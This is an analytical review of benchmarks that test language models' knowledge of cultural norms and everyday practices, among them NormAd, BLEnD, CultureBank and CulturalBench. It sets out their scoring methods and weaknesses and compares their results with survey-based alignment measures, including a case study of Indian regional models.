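For conformity, sensitivity is the share of acceptable actions that a model accepts, and specificity is the share of unacceptable ones that it rejects. J is their sum minus 1, so a perfect model has a J of 1. A model that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0, the same as guessing. This makes J useful for models that tend to say yes, because that tendency alone doesn't raise their score. When given only the country, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 97.0% of acceptable actions and rejected 59.8% of unacceptable ones, so its J was 0.970 + 0.598 − 1 = 0.568.

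Average J for conformity fell from 0.876 when models were given the rule to 0.534 when they were given only the country. For applicability, it fell from 0.629 to 0.045, which is close to guessing. The individual results differ in ways that the single score doesn't show.

| Model | Accuracy (rule / country) | Conformity J (rule / country) | Applicability J (rule / country) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.928 / 0.653 | 0.965 / 0.878 | 0.807 / 0.150 |
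| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.895 / 0.559 | 0.964 / 0.568 | 0.808 / 0.110 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.802 / 0.495 | 0.941 / 0.430 | 0.546 / 0.016 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.754 / 0.555 | 0.910 / 0.606 | 0.721 / 0.078 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.745 / 0.557 | 0.851 / 0.516 | 0.485 / −0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.706 / 0.564 | 0.916 / 0.640 | 0.755 / 0.040 |
| Ministral-3B | 0.659 / 0.435 | 0.587 / 0.098 | 0.284 / −0.027 |

With the rule in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B has the second-lowest accuracy of the seven models, but it ranks third on applicability and fourth on conformity. Its accuracy is low because it almost never chose "neither" in the original format, where it got only 9% of neutral stories right. It usually identified irrelevant rules, however, when asked directly about relevance.

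The near-zero applicability scores when the prompt gives only the country don't show that models are bad at judging relevance. Peru surely has norms about greeting a host, so a model that says Peruvian norms apply to Maria's visit is giving a reasonable answer, even though the answer key marks it wrong. Singh and colleagues conclude that the prompt doesn't contain enough information to settle the question, and they don't claim that models do worse than people here.

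Even in the separate applicability test, the small models seem partly to have treated "the rule doesn't apply" as if it meant "the character didn't follow the rule". An unacceptable action is just as relevant to a rule as an acceptable one, so a model should answer "does not apply" equally often for both. With the rule in the prompt, Gemma 4 E4B gave that answer 56 percentage points more often for unacceptable actions, and the average gap for the five small models was 38 points.

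GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash had gaps of less than one point. When Gemma wrote a short rationale before answering, its gap shrank from 56 to 15 points. Singh and colleagues suspect that small models are limited in how they represent the two ideas, but they call this only suggestive. They also found that the gap changes sharply with the wording of the question, which may explain part of it.

### Two strong models with the same rules

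The two frontier models have almost the same conformity scores when the prompt states the rule (0.965 and 0.964). When it gives only a country's name, Gemini drops to 0.878, while GPT-5.6 Luna drops to 0.568, below two small Qwen models. Both can apply a stated norm, so the difference must come from what they do when the prompt doesn't state one.

One explanation is that Gemini has learned more about etiquette around the world. Another is that GPT-5.6 Luna is more lenient. It accepted 40% of violations but rejected only 3% of acceptable actions. Of 22 violations of gift-giving norms in Latin America, it accepted 19 and Gemini accepted one. Singh and colleagues also searched the models' written explanations for keywords. They found softening language in 81% of GPT-5.6 Luna's answers and 17% of Gemini's, while Gemini asserted a firm custom much more often (63% against 19%). A model that has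 learned a custom but treats it as optional gets the same mark as one that has not learned it.

The comparison is also uneven because Gemini always reasons internally before it answers, whereas Singh and colleagues had switched off GPT-5.6 Luna's hidden reasoning. Asking Luna for a short written rationale raised its country-level J only to 0.60, but this doesn't show how it would score with full reasoning.

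A model can also score low because it is too strict. Ministral-3B accepted only two of the 22 Latin American gift violations, nearly as few as Gemini, but when it had to answer yes or no, it also rejected 90% of acceptable actions. Its J of 0.098 reflects this strictness, while counting only the violations it accepted would make it look knowledgeable about Latin American gift norms.

### The corrected data

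Rao and colleagues have released two versions of the stories, and Singh and colleagues used the corrected one. It replaces 219 of the 797 neutral stories and changes the country attached to each of the 797. Maria's story, for example, was attached to Austria, the country it was written for, but is now attached to Peru, an incidental country used in building the neutral item. The countries attached to the yes and no stories did not change.

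Country-level scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, because models receive different prompts for almost a third of the stories. Scores on yes and no stories are safer to compare. The correction also doesn't solve the main problem, since a model can judge Maria's manners by Austrian or Peruvian standards and has no reason to answer "neither" in either case. The new stories may have introduced a small flaw, because a keyword search flagged 10 of the 219 as revealing whether the action is acceptable, up from one before the change. Excluding the flagged stories made almost no difference to the results.

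Other researchers have filtered out doubtful items. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a collection of tests of models' cognitive abilities, uses NormAd with only the country given as context and describes this as the most challenging setting. It first removed items that were ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key, then removed every question that all three of its baseline models answered correctly. Since models fail almost all neutral stories in this setting, the second filter would make these stories a much larger share of the test unless the first filter had already removed them. A low score on the remaining questions might therefore be a poor measure of how well a model knows etiquette.

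### Choosing a NormAd score to compare with a survey

When the prompt includes the rule of thumb, a model's score mostly measures reading and reasoning. If these scores correlated with survey-based alignment scores across models, general capability would be the most likely reason. Agarwal and colleagues, who used 71 NormAd questions to study Indian and American norms, reported the three levels separately, which at least makes it possible to tell these cases apart.

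The country-level score, the counterpart of a country-prompted survey score, comes closest to measuring what a model knows about a culture without help. But the published accuracy also counts the unanswerable neutral stories. J for conformity when the model is given only the country is better for comparison with surveys, because it leaves out those stories and corrects for a bias towards yes. The choice of measure affects how models rank, since four of the seven are practically tied on country-level accuracy, at 0.555 to 0.564, but have conformity scores from 0.516 to 0.640.

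Even the conformity score doesn't measure only cultural knowledge, because some of the acceptable actions would be polite almost anywhere. In an Egyptian story, Sarah greets everyone before she sits down, and a model could judge that acceptable without any knowledge of Egypt. Judging violations takes more cultural knowledge, especially when the behaviour would seem harmless in the cultures that models have learned most about.

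Small samples limit comparisons across countries. The benchmark has about 35 stories per country, of which about 24 are yes or no stories. If a model gets three-quarters of those 24 right, the margin of error is about plus or minus 17 percentage points, so a 10-point difference between Jordan and Finland, for example, could easily be due to chance.

Scores are steadier for groups of countries than for single countries, but the differences between groups are fairly small. Rao and colleagues found that the better early models did best on English-speaking countries and worse on African and Islamic ones. In Singh and colleagues' data, average country-level accuracy, with the three labels weighted equally, ranges from 0.492 for Latin America to 0.580 for the Confucian group. English-speaking countries come third at 0.551, and African-Islamic countries are at 0.504. Most of the uncertainty ranges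 overlap. Survey distances vary far more between countries, so a weak correlation between the two tests might arise partly because NormAd scores differ little beyond chance.

### Etiquette from one source, with one norm per country

The Cultural Atlas profiles cover the largest migrant populations in Australia, according to its *FAQ*, and most of their contributors live there. The profiles describe a setting that a first-generation migrant would probably recognise. If many of a country's migrants to Australia belong to a religious minority, the profile may give that minority's customs extra space. A WVS sample, by contrast, represents the people who live in the country. A model could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other because they describe somewhat different groups of people.

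The Cultural Atlas also warns readers not to use its profiles to form expectations about individuals, since every society contains groups that differ from the mainstream. NormAd turns the same profiles into answers that are right or wrong for a whole country. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises several other benchmarks for treating a few annotators' labels as a group's culture, which erases differences of class, gender, generation and religion. The same criticism applies to NormAd. In NormAd's own small human study, the South Korean students agreed with the answer key on only 60% of the Korean stories labelled unacceptable. There were only a handful of such stories, so the result could be due to chance, or the key could be stricter than young Koreans are. *CultureLens*, the set of norms that *The Culture Within* (2026)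 draws from the Atlas, also relies on a single source and gives one norm per country.

A survey of everyday norms can avoid this by recording how acceptable people find a given action. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with such ratings for 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. The models severely underestimated how much societies differ, and for many scenarios their estimates were only a weak guide to which societies were more accepting. They did better on some behaviours, especially kissing and flirting. A yes-or-no answer key can't detect that a model underestimates differences between societies. If a model estimates that Egyptians mildly disapprove of an action they find outrageous, it still answers no and is marked correct. The study also shows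 that researchers can measure everyday norms with surveys, so a situated test doesn't have to rely on a single norm per country.

Etiquette covers only part of a culture. Rao and colleagues call it a proxy, and their four topics leave out most of the subjects of value surveys, such as abortion, trust and national pride. The values attached to the stories don't solve this, so a researcher who wanted to compare survey answers and stories on the same value would have to sort the stories again. GPT-4 wrote the values to summarise particular rules. In all five of the GPT-3.5 failures that Rao and colleagues print, the value is some form of respect, although one of the rules concerns the number of flowers in a bouquet and another concerns leaving food on the plate.

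A model that judges manners correctly may also still violate norms in conversation. *Cultural Compass* (2026) applied NormAd's norms to the responses of Gemini 2 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All three models violated some norms, but did so less often for Western countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China or South Korea. The violation rates also depended on whether the user mentioned the country and what the user was trying to do. Neither factor varies within a NormAd story, which has a fixed label.

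## BLEnD and CultureBank: everyday knowledge and reported practice

NormAd's stories are about what a country's etiquette allows, but much of everyday life has little to do with etiquette. For example, people in Mexico eat tacos on the street. *BLEnD* and *CultureBank* test this kind of knowledge. For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people in 16 countries and regions the same questions about daily life. For *CultureBank*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) gathered descriptions of customs from social media comments.

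### BLEnD's questions and the people who answered them

At least two native speakers from each region wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics: food, sport, family, education, holidays and leisure, and work. Myung and colleagues asked them to avoid stereotypes, purely factual questions and yes-or-no questions, then removed duplicates and questions that made sense in only one place. This left 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They replaced "your country" with each region's name and had native speakers translate the questions, which produced 15,000 short-answer questions in 13 languages.

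For each BLEnD question, normally five people from the region in question answered without using search engines or chatbots. They could give up to three answers each or say they didn't know. Reviewers then merged variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep" and counted the votes. On average, the most popular answer got 3.16 votes out of five, so even people from the same place often disagreed.

For eight regions, including the United States, China and Iran, each region's answers came from 40 to 119 crowdworkers. In each of the other eight, the same five people answered every question. The five were all men in Ethiopia, all women in Assam and all under 30 in Azerbaijan. Three of the five North Koreans had spent less than half their lives in North Korea. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that so few people may not represent a whole country.

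### Scoring one question in two formats

One question is what street food people in the United States like to eat. Hot dogs got four votes, and hamburgers and tacos got one each. In the short-answer format, a response is correct if it contains any answer an annotator gave.

- "Hot dogs" scores 1.
- "Tacos" also scores 1, although only one person mentioned them.
- "Pizza" scores 0, although plenty of Americans eat it on the street.

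The number of votes an answer received doesn't affect the score, so "hot dogs" and "tacos" earn the same credit even if "hot dogs" got four times as many votes. Each model gets every question twice, once directly and once with an instruction to answer as a person from the region explaining its culture to a foreigner. A model that correctly answers "hot dogs" the first time but incorrectly answers "pizza" the second gets half a point. The region's score is the average over all questions, leaving out those that three or more annotators couldn't answer.

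In the multiple-choice format, only the answer with the most votes, here hot dogs, is correct. The three wrong options are mostly popular answers from other regions, at most one from each. GPT-4 checked that they didn't resemble anything the Americans had said. Tacos got five votes in Mexico but can't appear as a wrong option for the United States, because one American named them too. Doner kebab (five votes in Azerbaijan), stir-fried rice cakes (four in South Korea) and panipuri (four in Assam) could all appear. A model can therefore answer correctly by ruling out foods typical of other regions, without any information about what Americans usually eat.

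BLEnD's multiple-choice version exists only in English and leaves out questions on which no two people in a region agreed. It also weights topics differently from the short-answer version, because one template can generate many questions with different wrong options. Holidays account for 18% of the short-answer questions but 58% of Iran's 3,699 multiple-choice questions. Comparing a survey score with Iran's multiple-choice score therefore mostly means comparing it with knowledge of Iranian holidays.

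Even so, the regions that are difficult for models in one format are generally difficult in the other. Across the 16 regions, models' average scores on the English short-answer questions and on the multiple-choice questions have a correlation of 0.98. Because this correlation compares regions, we can't use it to tell whether the two formats rank models in the same order.

### Countries and prompt languages

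The 2024 models that Myung and colleagues tested did far better on well-documented countries. With questions in the local language, their average score was 79% for the United States, 69% for Spain, 51% for Iran, 21% for Northern Nigeria and 12% for Ethiopia. GPT-4's scores ranged from 83% for the United States to 26% for Ethiopia. It scored 81% for South Korea but 49% for North Korea, even though the two countries share a language.

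These scores depend on both knowledge of a country and command of its language. GPT-4 scored 46% for Ethiopia when the questions were in English instead of Amharic, which narrows the 57-point gap between Ethiopia and the United States by about 20 points. Myung and colleagues concluded that models do better in the local language when it is widely used, like Spanish, and better in English when the local language has few online resources. That holds for the average over all their models, but less well for the two strongest.

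| Region | GPT-4, local language / English (%) | Claude 3 Opus, local language / English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 79 / 68 | 79 / 61 |
| China | 77 / 71 | 77 / 67 |
| Iran | 73 / 65 | 78 / 61 |
| Azerbaijan | 62 / 65 | 70 / 61 |
| Assam | 49 / 54 | 52 / 49 |
| North Korea | 49 / 47 | 55 / 42 |
| Northern Nigeria | 46 / 38 | 46 / 35 |
| Ethiopia | 26 / 46 | 35 / 41 |

Claude 3 Opus did better in the local language than in English for 13 of the 14 regions where a comparison is possible, all except Ethiopia. The disadvantage of asking in a less common language may therefore shrink as models learn that language better. Some of the drop in English could also come from the answer key, because a model has to give the same English word that an annotator chose when translating the answer.

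The answer key also affects comparisons between countries. It has an average of 4.4 different answers per question for the United States but only 2.6 for Ethiopia, so a model has more ways to be right about Americans. But this can't explain the general pattern. GPT-4 did very well on South Korea, whose key has only 2.8 answers per question, and got less than half right on Assam, whose key has 4.7.

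Myung and colleagues also had people classify a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers. Almost half of those for Ethiopia were stereotypes. For West Java, the model often answered food questions with "seblak", a famous local dish, whatever the question was. For North Korea, most of the wrong answers described life in South Korea.

### From social media comments to CultureBank

CultureBank's entries come from people who chose to post about a custom online. Shi and colleagues started with 720,000 English comments on TikTok videos tagged "culturaldifference" or "cultureshock", posted between 2019 and 2023. They processed the comments in five main steps.

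1. A small classifier picked out about 400,000 comments that seemed to be about culture. It was right 79% of the time on a test set.
2. Llama 2 extracted the cultural group, the setting, who does what, and whether the comment endorses the behaviour.
3. A clustering program grouped comments that described the same behaviour, and the researchers discarded groups of fewer than five.
4. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, summarised each remaining group as a single "cultural descriptor".
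5. Automatic filters and human reviewers removed offensive material and personal information.

CultureBank contains about 23,000 cultural descriptors, 11,754 from TikTok and 11,236 drawn from 528,000 Reddit comments by a similar process. They cover nationalities as well as groups such as Californians and international students. In a check of 200 TikTok descriptors, annotators could trace 93% to related information online and considered 85% meaningful. The annotators didn't check whether the descriptors were true, because personal reports are difficult to verify.

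Each descriptor has an agreement level, the share of comments in its group that endorse the behaviour. The level is 0.8 for a descriptor about Norwegians eating sweets only on Saturdays and 0.1 for one about South Africans being frustrated at having to calculate prices and taxes. It measures agreement among commenters, who may not belong to the cultural group they describe. It is also ambiguous, because Shi and colleagues define it as the percentage of people who agree but had Llama 2 judge whether a comment treats the behaviour as a norm or a taboo. People can consider a behaviour common without approving of it.

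The process can also distort a custom. To group opposite statements together, Shi and colleagues could convert "Japanese do not give tips" into "Japanese give tips" and record the original as disagreement. This is probably why one of their descriptors says it is "customary for customers to attempt to tip service staff" in Japan, before adding that Japanese culture considers this rude or unnecessary.

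Shi and colleagues point out that people tend to post about things that surprise them. CultureBank therefore probably overrepresents striking differences and leaves out routines that nobody finds worth mentioning.

### Testing models with a client's question

For each descriptor, a version of Mixtral wrote a scenario in which a client asks for advice without mentioning the custom. In one, a newcomer from a warm country has started working in Reykjavik, where colleagues plan to bring small children to an outdoor event. The newcomer worries about children playing or napping in the cold and asks what to do. In the related descriptor, Icelandic parents customarily let babies nap outside.

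The model answers freely, and GPT-4 judges whether the answer implies the descriptor. The score is the probability GPT-4 gives to "yes", averaged over 1,169 test questions. Free answers are closer to how people use chatbots than yes-or-no verdicts are, but this scoring favors answers that mention one particular custom. An answer that sensibly advised the newcomer to ask the parents might score badly.

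The models' scores ranged only from 62.5 for the smallest Llama 2 to 66.9 for Mixtral, with GPT-4 at 66.1. GPT-4 did better on customs described in more than 50 comments (75.8) than on those described in 20 or fewer (65.0).

Shi and colleagues also tested the knowledge directly by asking whether most members of a group would agree with a behaviour. Among the six untrained models, GPT-3.5 rose from fifth on the scenarios to first on this test, and Mixtral fell from first to fourth. The rank correlation between the two tests is only about 0.26 across these models, even though both use the same descriptors. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but the test format clearly affects the rankings. The researchers noticed that GPT-4 often knew a custom when asked about it directly, but gave generic advice when a client's problem called for that knowledge.

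### Training on customs and testing on survey answers

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on CultureBank in two stages. They first trained the models on 9,402 descriptors rewritten as short paragraphs. They then took 2,000 scenario questions that the original model had answered poorly and trained on better answers, written by a model that was given the relevant descriptor. The second stage used either supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the better answers, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns to prefer them to worse ones.

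CultureBank tested its trained models on new CultureBank scenarios and on two tasks they had not been trained on. One was the survey questions of GlobalOpinionQA, with a country named in the prompt. The other was CultureNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another as an American or an Indian would. CultureNLI's labels come from people in the two countries, not from opinion surveys, so only GlobalOpinionQA tests whether learning about customs improves survey answers.

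| Model | CultureBank scenarios | GlobalOpinionQA | CultureNLI, US / India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62.5 | 83.6 | 39.2 / 39.5 |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 64.7 | 85.4 | 39.2 / 39.6 |
| Mixtral | 66.9 | 79.5 | 59.9 / 60.8 |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 67.5 | 81.8 | 61.5 / 61.3 |
| with DPO | 68.7 | 80.5 | 56.3 / 55.4 |

All three trained models improved on both the scenarios and the survey questions, by between 0.6 and 2.3 points. Human judges also preferred the trained models more often than the originals. They rated the DPO version of Mixtral as more culturally aware than the original in 36% of comparisons and equal in 49%. However, most of the cultures in question were not represented among the judges, who found the choice difficult, according to Shi and colleagues. The judges may have liked the trained models' shorter, more specific answers whether or not the details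 were right.

How much a model improves on one test doesn't predict how much it improves on the other. DPO raised Mixtral's scenario score three times as much as supervised fine-tuning did, but raised its survey score less than half as much. DPO also lowered both CultureNLI scores by several points, an exception to Shi and colleagues' summary that the trained models did better on both outside tasks.

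Comparing different models gives a different result from comparing the same model before and after training. Across the four open models with both scores before training, the correlation between the scenario and survey scores is about −0.59. Llama 2 7B did worst of the four on the scenarios but tied for first on the survey questions. With only four models, this is weak evidence of a general pattern.

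The survey score can also rise without any gain in knowledge. Suppose a country's answers split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% across four options. Under GlobalOpinionQA's formula, a model that gives every option 25%, without any information about the country, gets a similarity of about 0.69. A model that correctly identifies the most popular answer, but gives it 97% and the others 1% each, gets only about 0.51. If fine-tuning made the models less confident, their scores could have risen for that reason alone. Training the same models on an equal amount of unrelated text would help rule this out, but Shi and colleagues compared the trained models only with the originals. Their result is therefore weak evidence that knowledge of customs carries over to survey answers.

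### Different standards for a right answer

BLEnD, CultureBank and NormAd all score a model on everyday life in a named culture, but they use different standards of correctness.

| Test | Source of the right answer | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| BLEnD, short answers | What about five local people say is typical | Every recorded answer counts equally |
| BLEnD, multiple choice | The most popular of their answers | Less popular answers don't count |
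| CultureBank scenarios | A summary of at least five online comments | The descriptor mentions it in words |
| NormAd | A rule drawn from an edited country profile | Each story has one rule |
| Survey-based scores | A national sample's own opinions | The score uses the average or the full distribution |

BLEnD's multiple-choice form comes closest to testing recall of what most people do. In its short-answer form, a habit mentioned by one of five people counts as much as one mentioned by all five. CultureBank mixes what people say about themselves with what visitors say about them. Of the three, only NormAd consistently tests whether conduct is acceptable.

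A NormAd story is at least somewhat related to a survey question about respect or religion, but we can infer almost nothing about what Ethiopians consider important from knowing that they eat chips on the street. If BLEnD scores and survey scores agree across countries, the likely reason is that models were trained on more text about some countries than others.

Like a survey, BLEnD records how many people gave each answer. A researcher could compare those counts with the spread of a model's answers, as GlobalOpinionQA does, but five people per question are too few for a reliable distribution.

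### Clichés and survey statistics

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, criticise both everyday-knowledge tests and surveys. They argue that BLEnD's questions call for generalisations people don't agree on, such as what young Spaniards usually drink in nightclubs, so the answers tend towards what a tourist would find picturesque. They also think that translating the same questions for every country makes this worse and produces some that don't make sense, such as one about the main Thanksgiving dish in China.

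The charge of cliché fits some of BLEnD's recorded answers, such as tacos in Mexico, but not others. In Ethiopia, the most common answer for popular street food is chips, and in Northern Nigeria, the most common answer for what families with children do on weekends is sweeping. The error analysis also shows that GPT-4 often lost points by giving stereotyped answers, as with seblak in West Java. That analysis covered only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how many right answers are also clichés. The Thanksgiving problem mainly affects the short-answer version, because the multiple-choice version leaves out any question that an annotator in any region marked as not applicable.

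Branco and colleagues tested their criticism with two sets of questions in Portuguese. The first set has 232 questions translated and adapted from BLEnD. The second has 327 new questions, written by nine students, that anyone raised in Portugal should be able to answer. The new questions don't mention the country. For example, one asks in what year the republican revolution took place. Each model answered both sets with and without an instruction to assume a Portuguese context. One of the models, Gervásio, is a version of Llama with extra training for European Portuguese.

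| Model | New questions, without / with context (%) | BLEnD-style questions, without / with context (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 / 78 | 55 / 55 |
| Gervásio 70B | 40 / 61 | 52 / 53 |
| Llama 70B | 26 / 63 | 50 / 51 |
| Mistral 24B | 16 / 57 | 44 / 47 |
| Gervásio 8B | 11 / 39 | 42 / 43 |
| Llama 8B | 10 / 40 | 41 / 44 |

Without context, Gervásio 70B beats Llama 70B by 14 points on the new questions but by only 2 on the BLEnD-style ones. Branco and colleagues conclude that their questions are better at identifying a model specialised in Portuguese culture. But when the models are told which country the questions are about, Llama scores slightly higher than Gervásio at both sizes. The extra training seems to have changed the model's default country more than its knowledge of Portugal. The same distinction applies to default and country-prompted survey answers. BLEnD's questions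 already name the country, so an instruction to assume it adds little.

The new questions still separate the models better when all of them have the context. Gemini leads Llama 70B by 14 points on the new questions and by 3 on the BLEnD-style ones, where the larger models all score around 50%. Their scores may be similar because many of the BLEnD-style questions have several reasonable answers and the key accepts only one. The original BLEnD accepts several, which may be why the older GPT-4 reached 79% for Spain. The new set also had an advantage because its writers were asked to favour questions that chatbots get wrong. Its questions are precise partly because some ask about facts outside everyday life, such as the first king and the number of World Cup wins.

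Branco and colleagues argue against surveys but don't test them, since their experiments include no survey questions. They say that what a group regards as its culture often has nothing to do with class or education, and give the example that Portuguese people of every educational level love fado music. This is an objection to dividing respondents by education, as some studies do, but not to surveys in general, because a survey with a question about fado would show this pattern. They also say that the survey approach implies that a model can handle only one culture at best, but this is true only of the answers a model gives by default.

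If the parts of a model that help it answer BLEnD questions also help it answer survey questions, then survey questions have something to do with culture. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this on six open models in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*. They looked for neurons, the small computing units inside a model, that contributed to correct answers on BLEnD's food, sport and work questions. They excluded neurons that contributed even when the question was missing and those that mainly responded to the names of countries. Then they switched off the rest, which made up less than 1% of all neurons.

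The models' scores fell by up to 30% on tests of culture but changed little on general language tests. Yamamoto and colleagues report the same effect on BLEnD's other topics, on NormAd, and on WorldValuesBench, where the models had to predict a country's most common answer to WVS questions. This counts against the claim that surveys miss culture altogether. But the shared neurons may only help a model recall facts about countries, and a model could use them to answer correctly about a country's street food while still being wrong about its values.

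## Both kinds of test on twelve models: the case of India

If survey questions and everyday questions measure the same cultural fit, training a model for one country should improve its scores on both. Developers in several countries have built models for Indian users, mostly by further training existing models on text in Hindi and other Indian languages. Agarwal and colleagues ran two tests of values and two tests of practices on six of these models and six global ones.

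The Indian models, meaning those built for Indian users, are:

- Sarvam-M (24 billion parameters), trained further from Mistral 3.1
- Krutrim-2 (12 billion), which an Indian company seems to have trained from scratch
- Nanda (10 billion), a Hindi model
- Aryabhatta (8 billion), trained further from Gemma
- Airavata and Gajendra (7 billion each), both trained further from Llama 2

The global models are GPT-4o, Mistral 3.1, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and Aya 8B. Four Indian models are further-trained versions of three of these, so the study also shows what the extra training changed.

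### The four tests

The tests of values are the cultural map and 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. Agarwal and colleagues kept only questions on which Indians and Americans clearly differ, with a similarity of 0.6 or less between their answers. One question is whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. In India, 70% of respondents call it unacceptable, compared with 16% in the United States.

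The tests of practices are NormAd and *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. People wrote the *CulturalBench* questions from their own experience, such as what Singaporeans use to reserve seats (a packet of tissues). A chatbot helped with the wording, and the writers could then revise a question to make it harder for a model. Five people from the relevant country answered each question, and it stayed in the set only if at least four agreed on an answer. The current version has 1,696 questions on 45 countries and regions. Agarwal and colleagues used an earlier version with 1,227.

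The multiple-choice format makes CulturalBench easier than it looks. Chiu and colleagues tested a method that ignores the question and picks the option whose wording is most closely associated with the country's name, such as chopsticks for China. It scored 40.4%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also made a harder version, in which a model must correctly judge each of the four options true or false. OpenAI's o1, the best model they tested, fell from 89.6% to about 61%, while people scored 92.4%. Agarwal and colleagues used the easier multiple-choice format.

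| Test | Items | Runs per item |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural map | 10 WVS questions | 100 (ten system prompts, ten answers each) |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 94 questions | Every order of the options, up to 24 |
| CulturalBench | 46 Indian and 20 American questions | 120 (24 orders, five times each) |
| NormAd | 29 Indian stories and 42 or 49 American ones | 30 for each level of context (six orders, five times each) |

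The paper gives both 42 and 49 as the number of American stories. Its total of 71 stories fits 42.

Agarwal and colleagues also varied the prompt. By default, they asked the survey and CulturalBench questions in English without a persona. A second prompt told the model that it was an average person in the country, and a third translated the question into Hindi but left the instructions in English. They also tried an all-Hindi prompt, but report it only for the opinion questions because most of the Indian models followed Hindi instructions poorly. The models didn't have to give a valid answer to the opinion questions, because the researchers read the probability of each option directly from the model. They couldn't do this with GPT-4o, so it has no opinion score.

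### Measuring the tilt between India and the United States

A model can be similar to Indian opinion and even more similar to American opinion. To see which way a model leans, Agarwal and colleagues subtract one similarity from the other and divide by the distance between the two countries:

tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) / (1 − similarity between India and the US)

They calculate this for each question and take the average. The tilt runs from −1 (fully American) to +1 (fully Indian), because the difference between a model's distances to the two countries can't exceed the distance between the countries. Dividing by that distance gives a small difference more weight when the countries are close together.

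The table applies the formula to three imaginary models answering the alcohol question. The values were calculated for this report from the paper's percentages, rescaled to exclude people who gave none of the three main answers.

| Imaginary model | Similarity to India | Similarity to the US | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "morally unacceptable" | 0.61 | 0.19 | +0.85 |
| Always answers "not a moral issue" | 0.19 | 0.44 | −0.50 |
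| Gives each of the three answers equal odds | 0.65 | 0.82 | −0.34 |

Once again, the model that guesses scores higher on similarity to India than the model that always gives the most popular answer, but the tilt does distinguish the two. The guessing model still seems to lean towards the United States, though only because Americans are more evenly divided on alcohol than Indians are.

### The results side by side

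On the cultural map, the United States lies closer to India than any of the six Indian models does by default, so an average American's answers would be a better guess at India's position than those of a model built for Indians. Sarvam-M came closest of the six. In an earlier version of the study, with ten models, prompting the models to answer as an average Indian moved the global models 15% closer to India on average, but the Indian models only 3%.

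On the opinion questions, no model tilts significantly towards India. Sarvam-M's tilt is −0.22, or 22% of the way from neutral to fully American. The tilts were much larger in the earlier version of the paper, where even the least American model, Aryabhatta, was at −0.47. That is hard to reconcile with the similarities in the current version, where Aryabhatta is about equally close to both countries.

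The next table gives the default results for every model, ordered by similarity to Indian opinion. In each cell, the first number is for India and the second is for the United States. The table omits the map distances because Agarwal and colleagues show them only in charts.

| Model | Opinion similarity | CulturalBench (%) | NormAd, country alone (%) | NormAd, rule of thumb (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
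| Gajendra (Indian) | 0.61 / 0.61 | 45 / 59 | 37 / 40 | 39 / 46 |
| Aryabhatta (Indian) | 0.59 / 0.57 | 53 / 74 | 38 / 47 | 42 / 57 |
| Airavata (Indian) | 0.58 / 0.59 | 52 / 70 | 36 / 38 | 41 / 42 |
| Nanda (Indian) | 0.54 / 0.61 | 61 / 76 | 36 / 48 | 43 / 56 |
| Llama 2 | 0.47 / 0.51 | 57 / 69 | 36 / 44 | 39 / 48 |
| Sarvam-M (Indian) | 0.44 / 0.55 | 79 / 87 | 35 / 60 | 64 / 77 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.41 / 0.55 | 73 / 86 | 40 / 59 | 63 / 74 |
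| Krutrim-2 (Indian) | 0.35 / 0.46 | 73 / 84 | 50 / 62 | 68 / 73 |
| Mistral 3.1 | 0.33 / 0.43 | 81 / 92 | 61 / 56 | 78 / 88 |
| Aya | 0.29 / 0.38 | 68 / 91 | 47 / 65 | 66 / 72 |
| Gemma | 0.23 / 0.34 | 50 / 82 | 48 / 63 | 64 / 70 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 85 / 98 | 53 / 69 | 78 / 81 |

All twelve models did better on the American CulturalBench questions than on the Indian ones. When the NormAd prompt gave only the country, the Indian models averaged 38.6% on Indian norms and 49.1% on American norms, where chance is 33%. In the same condition, Mistral 3.1 got 61% on Indian norms and 56% on American ones. This is the only exception in the table to Agarwal and colleagues' statement that every model did better on American norms in every condition.

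The gap between the two countries doesn't prove that models know less about India, because the Indian and American items are different questions and may not be equally difficult. The share of neutral stories in NormAd, which models almost always fail when they aren't given the rule, could also differ between the countries. Comparing models on the same Indian items avoids both problems. The global models averaged 69% on CulturalBench's Indian items and 48% on NormAd's when given only the country, while the Indian models averaged 61% and 39%.

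Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the Indian models fit India no better than the global ones, on values or practices. For opinions, that conclusion depends on using the tilt. The Indian models' average similarity to Indian opinion is 0.52, compared with 0.35 for the global models, so someone looking only at average similarity would conclude that regional training had worked.

### Whether the tests rank the models alike

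Agarwal and colleagues don't correlate their tests with one another, so the correlations below are calculated from the values they published. They cover the eleven models with an opinion score and use only the Indian items. "Lean" is a model's similarity to Indian opinion minus its similarity to American opinion, before that difference is divided by the distance between the countries.

| | CulturalBench | NormAd, country alone | NormAd, rule of thumb |
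|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to Indian opinion | −0.47 | −0.73 | −0.84 |
| Lean towards Indian opinion | −0.73 | −0.47 | −0.82 |
| CulturalBench | – | 0.47 | 0.78 |

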